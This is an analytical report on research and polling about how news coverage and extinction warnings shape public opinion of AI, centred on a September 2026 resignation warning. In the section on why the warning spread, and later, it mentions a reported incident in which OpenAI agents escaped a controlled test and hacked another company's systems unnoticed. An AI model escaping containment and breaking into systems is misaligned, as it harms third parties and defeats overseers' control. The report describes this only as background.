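The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology. Three groups each saw five headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines were all about AI as a catastrophic threat, another's were about its present harms, and the third's were about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York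 Times* to keep the tone the same across groups.

Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing existential harm, present harms and benefits. In the later experiments they also rated how likely these outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating. The last column gives the result after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the many tests they ran, since some differences will look significant by chance.

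| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
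| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

A rise of 0.28 on a five-point scale is equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers moving up one step and the rest not changing. The effect is modest, though it came from only five headlines.

When people saw extinction stories, six of the seven changes in their ratings of present harms were rises, though most of the rises were too small to be sure of. If the stories distracted people from present harms, those ratings should have fallen. The one fall came in May and didn't reappear in the larger June experiment. Participants also rated AI as less capable of causing existential harm than present harm, and thought existential harm less likely, so five headlines didn't reverse their priorities.

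This is good evidence against the idea that individuals have a fixed stock of worry, but much weaker evidence about institutions. A person can give high ratings to extinction and to biased hiring software in the same questionnaire, but a newspaper has one front page and a minister has limited time for AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes this point, noting that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes was also cautious when the University of Zurich announced the study, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

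### Articles about robots in factories

Readers can notice that an article is negative without becoming more negative about its subject. Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026) measured both reactions in *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*. They gave about 1,150 Germans, matched to the working population by age and gender, one of six invented newspaper articles about "cobots", robots that work beside people in factories. The articles covered jobs, workers' autonomy or safety, with a positive and a negative version for each topic. According to the positive safety article, robots could cut severe injuries by 30 percent, while according to the negative one, they could increase them by 30 percent.

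Participants first rated the article on pairs of words such as "reassuring" and "frightening", then rated cobots. Whether they had read a positive or a negative version of the article accounted for about 38 percent of the variation in the article ratings and about 5 percent of the variation in the cobot ratings. The table gives the average cobot ratings as percentages of the maximum.

| Rating of cobots | After a negative article | After a positive article | Difference in points |
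|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 55.8 | 61.4 | 5.6 |
| Benefits | 62.8 | 64.8 | 2.0 |
| Overall value | 56.8 | 60.0 | 3.2 |

Brauner and colleagues call the top row "perceived risks", but the answers behind it show that a higher score means people thought cobots safer.

They conclude from the 38 percent that the articles shaped participants' views. That figure mostly shows that people can tell good news from bad. The 5 percent is the better measure of persuasion, and even readers of negative articles rated cobots above the middle of the scale. Every group read an article, so the experiment can't show whether the positive articles raised opinions or the negative ones lowered them. The articles differed in their claims as well as their emphasis, so the experiment tested contradictory information as much as framing. The effect on safety ratings depended on the article's topic, so the average may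 hide a larger effect from the articles about injuries.

Negative articles may also have changed how people weighed the risks and benefits of cobots. Among people who had read a negative article, those who thought cobots were dangerous gave less weight to their benefits. Among people who had read a positive article, the weight given to benefits did not depend on how dangerous they thought cobots were. The statistical evidence for this difference is weaker than for the others. If it holds, negative coverage could make people less receptive to good news about a technology even when it hardly changes their overall opinion.

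### Alarming texts and humanlike words

Journalists often write that AI "thinks" or "decides", and critics worry that such words lead readers to overestimate it. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, prepared reading material of seven or eight pages about either language models or systems that recommend films and products. Each text had a version with humanlike wording and a version without it. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while the other said that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading one of these texts, 718 Americans answered questions about responsibility for harm, loss of human control, the replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's impact on society. The humanlike wording made little or no difference to their answers on any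 of these topics.

Another 97 people read extracts from three articles about AI catastrophe, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they were more negative about AI's impact on society and less confident that testing can make it safe. The evidence for the first change was overwhelming. But there was no clear change in how far they agreed that humans might lose control of AI, the danger such articles usually describe. The articles seem to have changed their general attitude to AI more than their belief in this danger. Alternatively, the questions about control before and after may have been too different to compare, since Hou and colleagues varied them to avoid repetition. The researchers also compared this group's answers only with its own earlier ones, and people who are asked the same question twice within an hour, with a frightening text in between, can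 guess which answer is expected.

Together with Hoes and Gilardi's results, this suggests that alarming coverage makes AI seem both more powerful and worse for society. The first effect would bring the public closer to the expert panel's view of the size of AI's impact, while the second would move the public further from what most experts think about whether AI is good for society.

People can come to believe in a risk without caring much about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Extinction did worst in every demographic group. The researchers work for organisations that want action on AI risk, including the Seismic Foundation, and regard the case for existential risk as sound, so they had no motive to find that it fails as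 a message. They explain the result by saying that people defend themselves against reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The first reason is in some tension with Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, in which people who read about extinction took the possibility more seriously. Perhaps those readers accepted the risk but ranked it below everyday worries such as rent.

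### Who changes their mind?

In March 2026, Nate Soares summarised the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at a public talk at Harvard, and Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Their median estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment rose from the band around 50 percent to the band around 70 percent.

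The audience's views shifted less than the jump in the median suggests, because 61 percent didn't change their answer and the average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median jumped because the survey offered wide bands, so a few people crossing a boundary can move it from one band to the next. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimate, and none raised it.

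The survey had no control group, since everyone heard the same talk, and the speaker was one of its two authors. The audience had chosen to attend an event with "everyone dies" in the title. About half of the roughly 180 people there aren't in the matched results, and those who left early may have been the least convinced. Still, it makes sense that newcomers move most, since they are hearing the arguments for the first time. Field gave AI experts articles on safety to read and saw only a slight shift towards concern, too weak to distinguish from chance in a survey of 111 people. If coverage moves the public more than specialists, a year of one-sided stories could widen or narrow the gap between them, depending on which side the stories favoured.

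### Do the effects last?

All these researchers measured opinions in the same sitting as the reading, or on the same evening as the talk. The best recent evidence on whether such effects last comes from a different kind of persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an AI or a skilled human tried to change people's minds in written conversations. Immediately afterwards, the AI had shifted attitudes by 12.9 percentage points and the humans by 7.3. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk to 1.9 points and the humans' to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A few headlines probably influence people less than a tailored conversation, so their effects are unlikely to last longer.

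Some effects may grow with time instead. PsyPost's *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief* describes experiments on health news in which readers at first trusted headlines with sensational openings less than plain ones. Fifty-four days later, belief in the sensational headlines had risen, apparently because the initial suspicion had worn off. The same happened after two weeks in a second study. None of the headlines concerned AI, but testing readers on the day they see a lurid story about superintelligence could understate its influence as well as exaggerate it.

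### One article and years of news

Someone who follows the news may see hundreds of stories about AI in a year, and multiplying the effect of one story won't give their combined effect. Suppose a single alarming story raises a reader's worry by one point, and a fifth of the added worry wears off each month, roughly the rate in the persuasion study if the fading was steady. If the reader sees one such story a month and each has the full effect, the added worry climbs towards five points (1 ÷ 0.2). If each story has only half the effect of the one before, because the reader is getting used to them, the added worry peaks at about 1.3 points and then fades almost to nothing. An experiment with one story would produce the same result in both cases.

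Another difficulty is that the control group had also been exposed to AI news. Hoes and Gilardi showed it no headlines, but by 2024 its members had lived through more than a year of stories about AI and extinction, including *Time*'s cover. The experiments therefore measured the effect of five more headlines, and earlier ones may have had a larger effect. Experiments may also overstate the effect of news because they make participants pay attention. Hou and colleagues dropped anyone who scored below seven out of nine on a reading test, whereas an ordinary reader scrolls past most stories and may see a reassuring one next. So an experiment with one exposure can show that a kind of story can change an opinion, and in which direction, but not how much of the public's present opinion the news has produced.

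Brauner et al. and Hou et al. both recommend studying longer exposure. A researcher could pay randomly chosen people to receive different AI newsletters for six months, then question them again six months after the newsletters stop.

Internet searches are a rough measure of how several years of coverage affected public attention to AI. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the open letters and summits of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. This looks like agenda-setting, with coverage of a particular harm raising interest in rules. But searches reflect only the minority who look something up, and they don't show what those people believed.

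### News readers and their opinions

Most research on public attitudes to AI relies on surveys, which can cover years of ordinary news use but can't easily show causation. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications, of which nearly 60 percent used surveys and about 12 percent used experiments within surveys. One large international comparison in the review found that people who often follow science news trust AI more. Other work links negative or exaggerated portrayals in popular media with greater concern about losing control. These findings are compatible, since science news and films about killer robots give very different accounts of AI.

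*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,519 American adults in October 2025. Among people who paid attention to news about new technologies, especially their political or ethical implications, 60 percent supported industry funding for AI research, compared with 52 percent of all respondents. The researchers write that attention to media "increased" support, but the survey questioned each person only once, so it can't show that attention caused the difference.

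Such a gap could arise even if news had no effect. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, half are interested in technology. Of the interested half, 60 percent read AI news and 60 percent support AI research. Of the other half, 20 percent read AI news and 40 percent support the research. Within each half, readers and non-readers are equally likely to support it. Overall, 220 of the 400 readers (55 percent) support the research, compared with 280 of the 600 non-readers (47 percent). Interest in technology produces this eight-point gap by making people more likely both to read AI news and to support AI research.

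People's opinions can also affect what they read. Someone worried about their job may look for stories about automation, and a survey could then make it seem that the news caused the worry. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people who were interested in AI and searched for information about it were more aware of the European Union's rules. Because people choose whether to search, this link probably reflects who searches as much as what they find. Support for regulation depended more on trust, perceived risk and whether people thought existing policy was adequate.

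Even surveys that question the same people repeatedly can't establish whether news coverage changes attitudes, because something else, such as being laid off, could have changed both what people read and what they think. The links between news use and attitudes are therefore useful mainly for choosing what to test. The experiments suggest that coverage has some influence, but they don't support attributing the whole gap between readers and non-readers to it.

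### What people know about AI

People tend to overestimate how much they know about AI. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites polls from 2023 in which about two thirds of Americans and Britons said they had a good understanding of AI. People did worse when researchers tested them. In a British survey from 2019 or earlier, 42 percent could give a plausible definition of AI and a quarter thought it meant robots. In 2018, only 28 percent of American adults knew that Netflix's or Amazon's recommendations used AI. These tests are older than the polls, so some of the gap must have closed after ChatGPT came out.

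People can also credit AI with more independence than it has. Biały and colleagues describe a 2020 study of 264 visitors to an American state fair, in which 88 percent wrongly believed that surgical robots already operated on their own, rather than under a surgeon's control. The same person could easily make this mistake and also fail to notice the AI in film recommendations.

Eom and colleagues' survey shows much better knowledge of chatbots' mistakes. Three quarters of Americans agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it sounds definite, and two thirds agreed that AI can make things up even when connected to the internet. Eighteen percent thought a well-written prompt would always produce the truth. Another result matters more for the debate about catastrophe: 42 percent agreed that generative AI systems can only do what humans tell them to do. People who believe that will find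 it hard to see how a company could lose control of such a system, whatever news coverage they see.

Surveys more often ask how much people have heard about AI than where they heard it. Eom and colleagues' results suggest that personal use is an important source, since 53 percent had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real, while 47 percent had heard people say that AI can make such mistakes, or "hallucinate". Conversation matters too. Trippenbach and colleagues cite election research, going back to the 1940s, which found that influential people in voters' own communities did the most to shape their decisions. Many people may therefore hear about an article from a colleague who read it. Anthis and colleagues found that even AI professionals have trouble with conversations about AI.

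People can learn from using a chatbot that it makes mistakes, but not what a much more capable system would do in 2040. For that they depend on what other people tell them, so coverage should influence beliefs about extinction or mass unemployment more than beliefs about chatbots' reliability.

According to Dreksler and colleagues, people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic about it, but they can also be more concerned about particular risks. Biały and colleagues found that familiarity with AI is correlated with trust in it across many studies. At Harvard, by contrast, people who had read a great deal about existential risk started with much the same estimates of it as those who had read little. Surveys often group knowledge of how AI works with knowledge of the arguments about catastrophe, though the two are different.

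Giving people facts doesn't necessarily make them trust AI. Biały and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which telling Americans that AI was better than doctors at diagnosis did not increase their trust in it. Offering them a choice between the AI and a doctor, while strongly nudging them towards the AI, greatly increased their trust. Someone who distrusts an AI diagnosis may understand that it is accurate but object to having no say.

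### How people may hear "10 percent"

Probabilities of catastrophe are especially easy to misunderstand. If an engineer says that a bridge has a 10 percent chance of collapsing this year, the number comes from load tests, measurements of the steel and the record of similar bridges. An inspector could check it, because if the method is sound, about one in ten bridges with that rating will collapse within the year. When a researcher at an AI company says there is a 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone, there is no record of similar cases to use. The number expresses how strongly the researcher believes it, much like the odds at which a person would accept a bet, and two colleagues with the same evidence may say 1 percent and 50 percent.

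When an AI researcher says there is a 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone, listeners can easily mistake this personal judgement for a measurement. The researcher works in a laboratory, builds the product and speaks in percentages, so they may assume that the company tested its AI and found that it fails one time in ten. They may then think that the chatbot on their phone is the danger, when the researcher means a future system. Or they may decide that the researcher can't be serious, since nobody would open a bridge with a 10 percent chance of collapse. People who learn that the number is a personal judgement may make the opposite mistake and take "not measured" to mean "close to zero". But a sincere belief that there is a one in ten chance of killing everyone would justify a great deal of caution, however the person arrived at it.

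The number also depends on what the question assumes. Kestin and Soares asked their audience to suppose that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference. They took the question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. In that survey, which did not include the condition, the median answer was 5 percent and the average was 16.2 percent. The Harvard audience was also self-selected and answered more than two years later, so the wording explains only part of the gap between 5 and 50 percent. But wording can matter a lot. Someone who thinks the risk is 30 percent if nobody intervenes and close to zero otherwise, and that there is a one in three chance that nobody will intervene, can truthfully say either "30 percent" or "10 percent".

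Even careful writers can make different survey questions look alike. Hoes and Gilardi cite a median of 5 percent from an earlier survey of researchers, which they describe as the chance of outcomes such as extinction from AI that reaches human-level intelligence. The median in the 2023 survey was also 5 percent, but its question covered future advances in AI generally and included permanent disempowerment. A reader who saw both figures would reasonably conclude that researchers' opinion hadn't changed, even though the questions differed.

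A reporter can prevent much of this confusion by explaining in one sentence that the figure is the speaker's own judgement, what outcome and date it covers, and whether it assumes governments do nothing. Researchers could test this by showing readers the same "10 percent" figure, adding the sentence for a randomly chosen group, and asking everyone where they think the number came from.

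## Did the extinction warnings of September 2026 change public opinion?

Headline experiments show how a few minutes of reading affects opinion. In September 2026, a warning of human extinction reached a mass audience within days, and pollsters who had been asking Americans about AI all year kept polling afterward. The episode has no control group, since almost anyone could have heard the news, but it is the closest thing yet to a national test of alarming publicity.

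### The warning and the response

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation on X in the week of 7 September. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją*, a Polish news report, also quotes him as writing that the people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone before the end of the decade.

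Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. According to Axios, this made the warning vastly more explosive. Readers could dismiss a departing employee as disgruntled, but Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, where his job was to prevent the disaster he described.

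Politicians reacted within about two days, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, proposed banning it. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling for AI companies to slow the race, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman backed the idea. Three days later Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, both headlined the "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Trump called the fears a hoax.

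Most polls cited as evidence of the warnings' effect began after Amodei's essay. They measure the combined response to a resignation, a scientist's estimate, a company's change of position and a president's dismissal, so they can't show which of these mattered.

### Why did this warning spread?

Coxon's argument wasn't new. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the same danger. After resigning from OpenAI in May 2024, Jan Leike wrote that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety, and his post got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and his warning got about a million views in 48 hours. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, at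 least 16 times Leike's total.

The number of views overstates how many Americans read a post, because one person can account for several views, many viewers live outside the United States, and people can scroll past a post without reading it. But these complications are too small to explain the gap between one million and 100 million.

Lichtenberg thinks the timing made the difference. When Hinton left Google, few people objected to data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI. By September 2026 large majorities opposed new ones near their homes, so Coxon was addressing people who already disliked the industry. The public also had a recent example of AI out of control. Over the summer OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and that neither company had noticed at first.

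Lichtenberg's other explanation is the "availability cascade", a term the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use for a belief that spreads because people keep hearing it. When people repeat a fear, it comes to mind more easily. People tend to treat what comes to mind easily as likely, so more of them express the fear, and the cycle continues.

A related idea, the information cascade, shows how this can happen even among sensible people. Suppose people announce one after another whether they think a danger is real. Each has researched it privately, with a two in three chance of getting the right answer, and has seen the earlier announcements. If the first two people say the danger is real, a third whose own research suggested otherwise has two equally reliable opinions against their own, and reasonably joins the first two. Everyone after that does the same, whatever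 they found privately. If the danger is imaginary, the first two people will both be wrong one time in nine (1/3 × 1/3), and everyone after them will be wrong as well. If it is real, the first two will both be right four times in nine, and everyone after them will be right only because they copied.

A cascade can therefore spread a true warning or a false one, and the millionth endorsement adds almost no evidence beyond the first few. Coxon's 100 million views are not evidence that he was more right than Sharma. The early endorsements are stronger evidence, because Hubinger and two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, were reporting their own judgement and that of colleagues. But the three had probably seen much of the same evidence and discussed it with each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers would be.

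The timing and cascade explanations are compatible, since a cascade starts more easily among people who are already worried. Both are hard to test with only half a dozen warnings, which differed in many ways. Sharma's post came out in February, just as opinion was turning against data centres, and reached an audience a hundredth the size of Coxon's. Perhaps the public was not yet worried enough, or perhaps Sharma had no one in Hubinger's role.

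### Polls that can't form a trend

The simplest way to look for an effect is to compare polls about extinction from before and after the post. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27 percent of registered voters thought in early June that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. In a Politico poll three months later, 63 percent of adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) breaks that figure down into 17 percent who thought destruction almost certain, 20 percent who saw a significant risk and 26 percent who saw a moderate one. These figures don't show that fear of extinction more than doubled over the summer, because the first counts only people who thought extinction likely, while the second includes people who saw a moderate risk.

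Other polls from the same period would support quite different headlines. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives an even higher figure than Politico's, while The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports one about half as high, from a national Ipsos poll for ABC News and *The Washington Post*. The table also includes two polls from 2025, one by YouGov (2025) and one by YouGov for Yahoo.

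| Pollster and date | People polled | Answer counted | % |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 43 |
| Yahoo and YouGov, October 2025 | Adults | Likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53 |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27 |
| Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63 |
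| Quinnipiac University, 30 September 2026 | Adults | Concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 73 |
| ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos, October 2026 | Adults | High risk of human extinction | 33 |

The second and last rows don't show that fear of extinction fell by 20 points in the year of Coxon's post. That conclusion would be as unsound as the doubling, because the polls asked different questions. A woman who has long agreed with Hubinger that the chance of extinction is a little over 10 percent would tell YouGov and Quinnipiac that she is concerned, and Politico that the risk is moderate or significant. She would tell The Argument that extinction isn't likely, because 10 percent is far below half. Her answer to ABC would depend on whether she considers a one in ten chance of everyone dying "high". Pollsters could count her as worried in September and unworried in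 June although she hadn't changed her mind.

Poll questions about the speed of AI development have the same problem. In an Associated Press-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). That suggests a modest rise from the 59 percent in a Fox News poll of January 2026, cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But it suggests a fall from the 71 percent YouGov (2026) found in May, four months before Coxon resigned.

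Support for slowing AI development also predates the September warnings, so it can't be read as a reaction to them. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in December 2025 eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to a rapid one meant to keep ahead of countries like China. In a Politico poll in September 2026, 48 percent of Americans said companies should pause work on more advanced AI, and 31 percent wanted it to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a poll of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, found that people wanted to slow development but not stop it.

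Politico also commissioned the same poll in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Between 45 and 51 percent in each of the six countries favoured a pause, as The Insider reports, and between 55 and 65 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Without a poll from August, nobody can tell whether the warnings alarmed people in the other five countries about as much as Americans or whether this wording produces high numbers anywhere.

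### Questions that stayed the same

A better test is to ask the same question before and after the warnings. Reuters and Ipsos have asked Americans since March 2026 whether AI is having a positive or negative impact on society. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39 percent said negative in the poll that ended on 20 September, up from 36 percent in August and the highest so far. Eleven percent said positive, and the other half weren't sure or didn't answer.

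The September poll covered 1,277 adults and had a margin of error of three points. If the August sample was similar, the margin of error for the change between the polls is about four points (3 × √2 ≈ 4.2), because both polls have sampling error. A three-point rise is within that margin. Two such polls would differ by three points or more about one time in six even if nobody had changed their mind.

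The warnings may still have had an effect, since the same arithmetic allows for anything from a fall of one point to a rise of seven. To detect a true three-point change reliably, Ipsos would need around 4,000 people in each poll. This is feasible, as it interviewed 4,446 for a Reuters poll on AI in August 2025, according to The Daily Star's *US adults fear AI could steal jobs, Reuters poll shows*. Several later polls that stayed at 39 percent or higher would also be more convincing than one.

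The Reuters question is also a poor match for the warning, because it is about the impact AI is having now, whereas Coxon warned about what it might do by 2030. Someone he persuaded could still say that AI has been good for society so far. The wording makes a large difference too. When ABC asked whether AI is good or bad for society, almost everyone picked a side, with 57 percent saying bad and 42 percent good. If the two samples held similar views, most of the people who told Reuters they weren't sure would lean towards "good" when pressed. So the undecided half of the country, which a new warning might sway, was apparently not very hostile to AI.

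YouGov has the longest series on extinction itself. In November 2023, 43 percent of 1,989 adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race (YouGov 2023). The share was 36 percent about a year later, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, then 37 percent in March 2025 and 43 percent that June. Because the series had moved six or seven points without any event like Coxon's post, a change of that size in September 2026 would be hard to distinguish from its usual movement. Early in 2026 YouGov asked instead whether "a technology" would end the human race, and 41 percent were concerned. That figure doesn't belong in the series, since some respondents were presumably thinking of nuclear weapons.

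YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023 with September 2026. Concern rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals, far too large a change to be chance, and stayed almost level among conservatives, at 45 and then 44 percent. But Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) shows nearly the same rise among liberals by June, on a general question about AI in daily life. Between 2023 and June 2026, the share of liberal Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 45 to 63 percent, while the share of conservative Republicans fell by 14 points. The two questions aren't the same, but the similar rises suggest that liberals had become much more worried about AI before they had heard of Coxon.

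### What else was changing

Opinion about data centres changed earlier and more clearly than opinion about extinction. In separate trackers by Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup, an even three-way split became majority opposition in February and March 2026. In a Quinnipiac poll that March, 65 percent of adults opposed an AI data centre in their community. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) gives opponents' main reasons as electricity costs (72 percent) and water use (64 percent). Lichtenberg reports that by September, 77 percent of Americans were worried about rising electricity rates. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction.

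Someone whose power bill has gone up may well tell Reuters that AI is having a negative impact on society without having any view about superintelligence. So data centres could explain all of the three-point rise, if the rise was real.

Anger about data centres and bills is a less convincing explanation for fear of extinction. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* argues that the two are separate forms of opposition to the same industry. Polling by party gives this some support. In an Associated Press poll that Common Dreams cites, about 60 percent of voters supported limits on new data centres, whichever party they favoured. In the ABC poll, 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction. If anger about bills were turning into fear of extinction, that fear should be similarly common in both parties. Politico's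 figures support this less clearly, since 17 percent on each side thought destruction almost certain. Adding the "significant" and "moderate" answers, however, brings the totals to 61 percent of Trump's voters and 72 percent of Kamala Harris's.

Worry about jobs also predated the warnings. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 70 percent of Americans thought AI was likely to reduce job opportunities. In Pew's surveys, the recent increase came almost entirely from Democrats, 75 percent of whom expected fewer jobs in June 2026, up from 58 percent in 2024. The Republican share slipped from 70 to 68 percent. CBS News found that people who expected job losses were more pessimistic about AI in general. Job fears could explain a long decline in opinion of AI, but it's difficult to see why they would have jumped in the second week of September.

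The escape of OpenAI's agents is a harder rival explanation to rule out, because it involved the same danger that Coxon described. It happened before the August poll, so any immediate effect on opinion would already be included in the 36 percent and couldn't explain a later rise. But the escape may have affected opinion later, because many people probably first heard of it in September, when reporters mentioned it to explain why anyone would take Coxon seriously. In that case, the warning and the incident would have worked together, and no poll could separate their effects.

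Personal use is the least likely explanation for a sudden change in opinion, because people take up chatbots gradually, but it may matter over years. In YouGov's June 2025 poll, 51 percent of people who used AI at least weekly thought it would be good for society, compared with 26 percent nationally. But in an earlier YouGov poll, 63 percent of frequent users were concerned that AI might end humanity, compared with 37 percent of people who never used it. People who use AI seem more likely to see it as powerful, which makes both the hopes and the fears more believable. Some of this must be selection, since people who find AI impressive are more likely to use it.

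Party loyalty may also have changed how people heard the warning. After Trump called it a hoax, a Republican who said AI might cause extinction was contradicting the president. This could have held down worry among conservatives and raised it among liberals, and a national average would hide both effects. Checking this would require polling the same people before and after Trump spoke.

### Attention, belief and salience

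The warnings got attention. In the Reuters poll, 69 percent of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. People overstate how closely they follow the news, and there is no comparable figure for Leike's or Sharma's warning, but it is unusual for most Americans to say they know about a story on AI safety.

There is much less evidence on belief. Fear of extinction was already common before September, and no pollster has published answers to the same extinction question from both August and late September. The ranking of dangers doesn't seem to have changed much. Extinction came last among people's concerns in the Seismic Foundation's research before the warnings. It also came last when ABC asked Americans in October about five possible consequences of AI. A third saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 73 percent for hacking, 65 percent for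 job losses, 62 percent for people losing the ability to make their own decisions and 54 percent for greater inequality. A month of headlines about extinction evidently didn't displace concern about everyday dangers, much as Hoes and Gilardi found in their experiments.

On the other hand, 33 percent is a large share of people to see a high risk of human extinction. The post's reach may have mattered most to people who had never heard the argument, since the people who changed their views at the Harvard talk were new to it.

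Salience is the hardest of the three to judge, although it may matter most to politicians. In The Argument's June poll, only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not name it as a top issue. That leaves about 2 percent who expected extinction and named AI, or roughly 7 percent of those who expected extinction. Among other voters, between 5 and 6 percent named AI. Voters who expected extinction were therefore hardly more likely than others to consider AI a top issue.

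People may give a pollster that answer without having thought through what it implies, and they may see nothing they could do about it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he worried about self-driving trucks taking his job. He recalled the film *Terminator* and said he had no way to control where AI was going. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks such opinions stay theoretical until something happens in voters' own lives, and then change quickly. His example is abortion. Polls showed that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. If he is right, even a widely read resignation letter is unlikely to shift opinion the way a serious accident would.

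Polls after September don't settle whether he is right. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about as many said the same about protecting workers, and most also rated the environment and economic growth highly. The Argument's question is a better measure of salience because respondents had to choose, whereas AP-NORC's could call everything important. Repeating The Argument's question with the same kind of sample would show whether the 6 percent has grown. Repeating the Annenberg Public Policy Center's (2026) questions could likewise show whether attitudes have changed, because it asked a randomly recruited panel identical questions in the spring and summer of 2026, just before the warnings.

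Even if AI had become much more important to voters, it might have had little effect on the midterms. The AP-NORC poll found that 67 percent of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, yet few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. A voter whom Coxon had frightened would therefore have had trouble choosing a candidate based on the issue.
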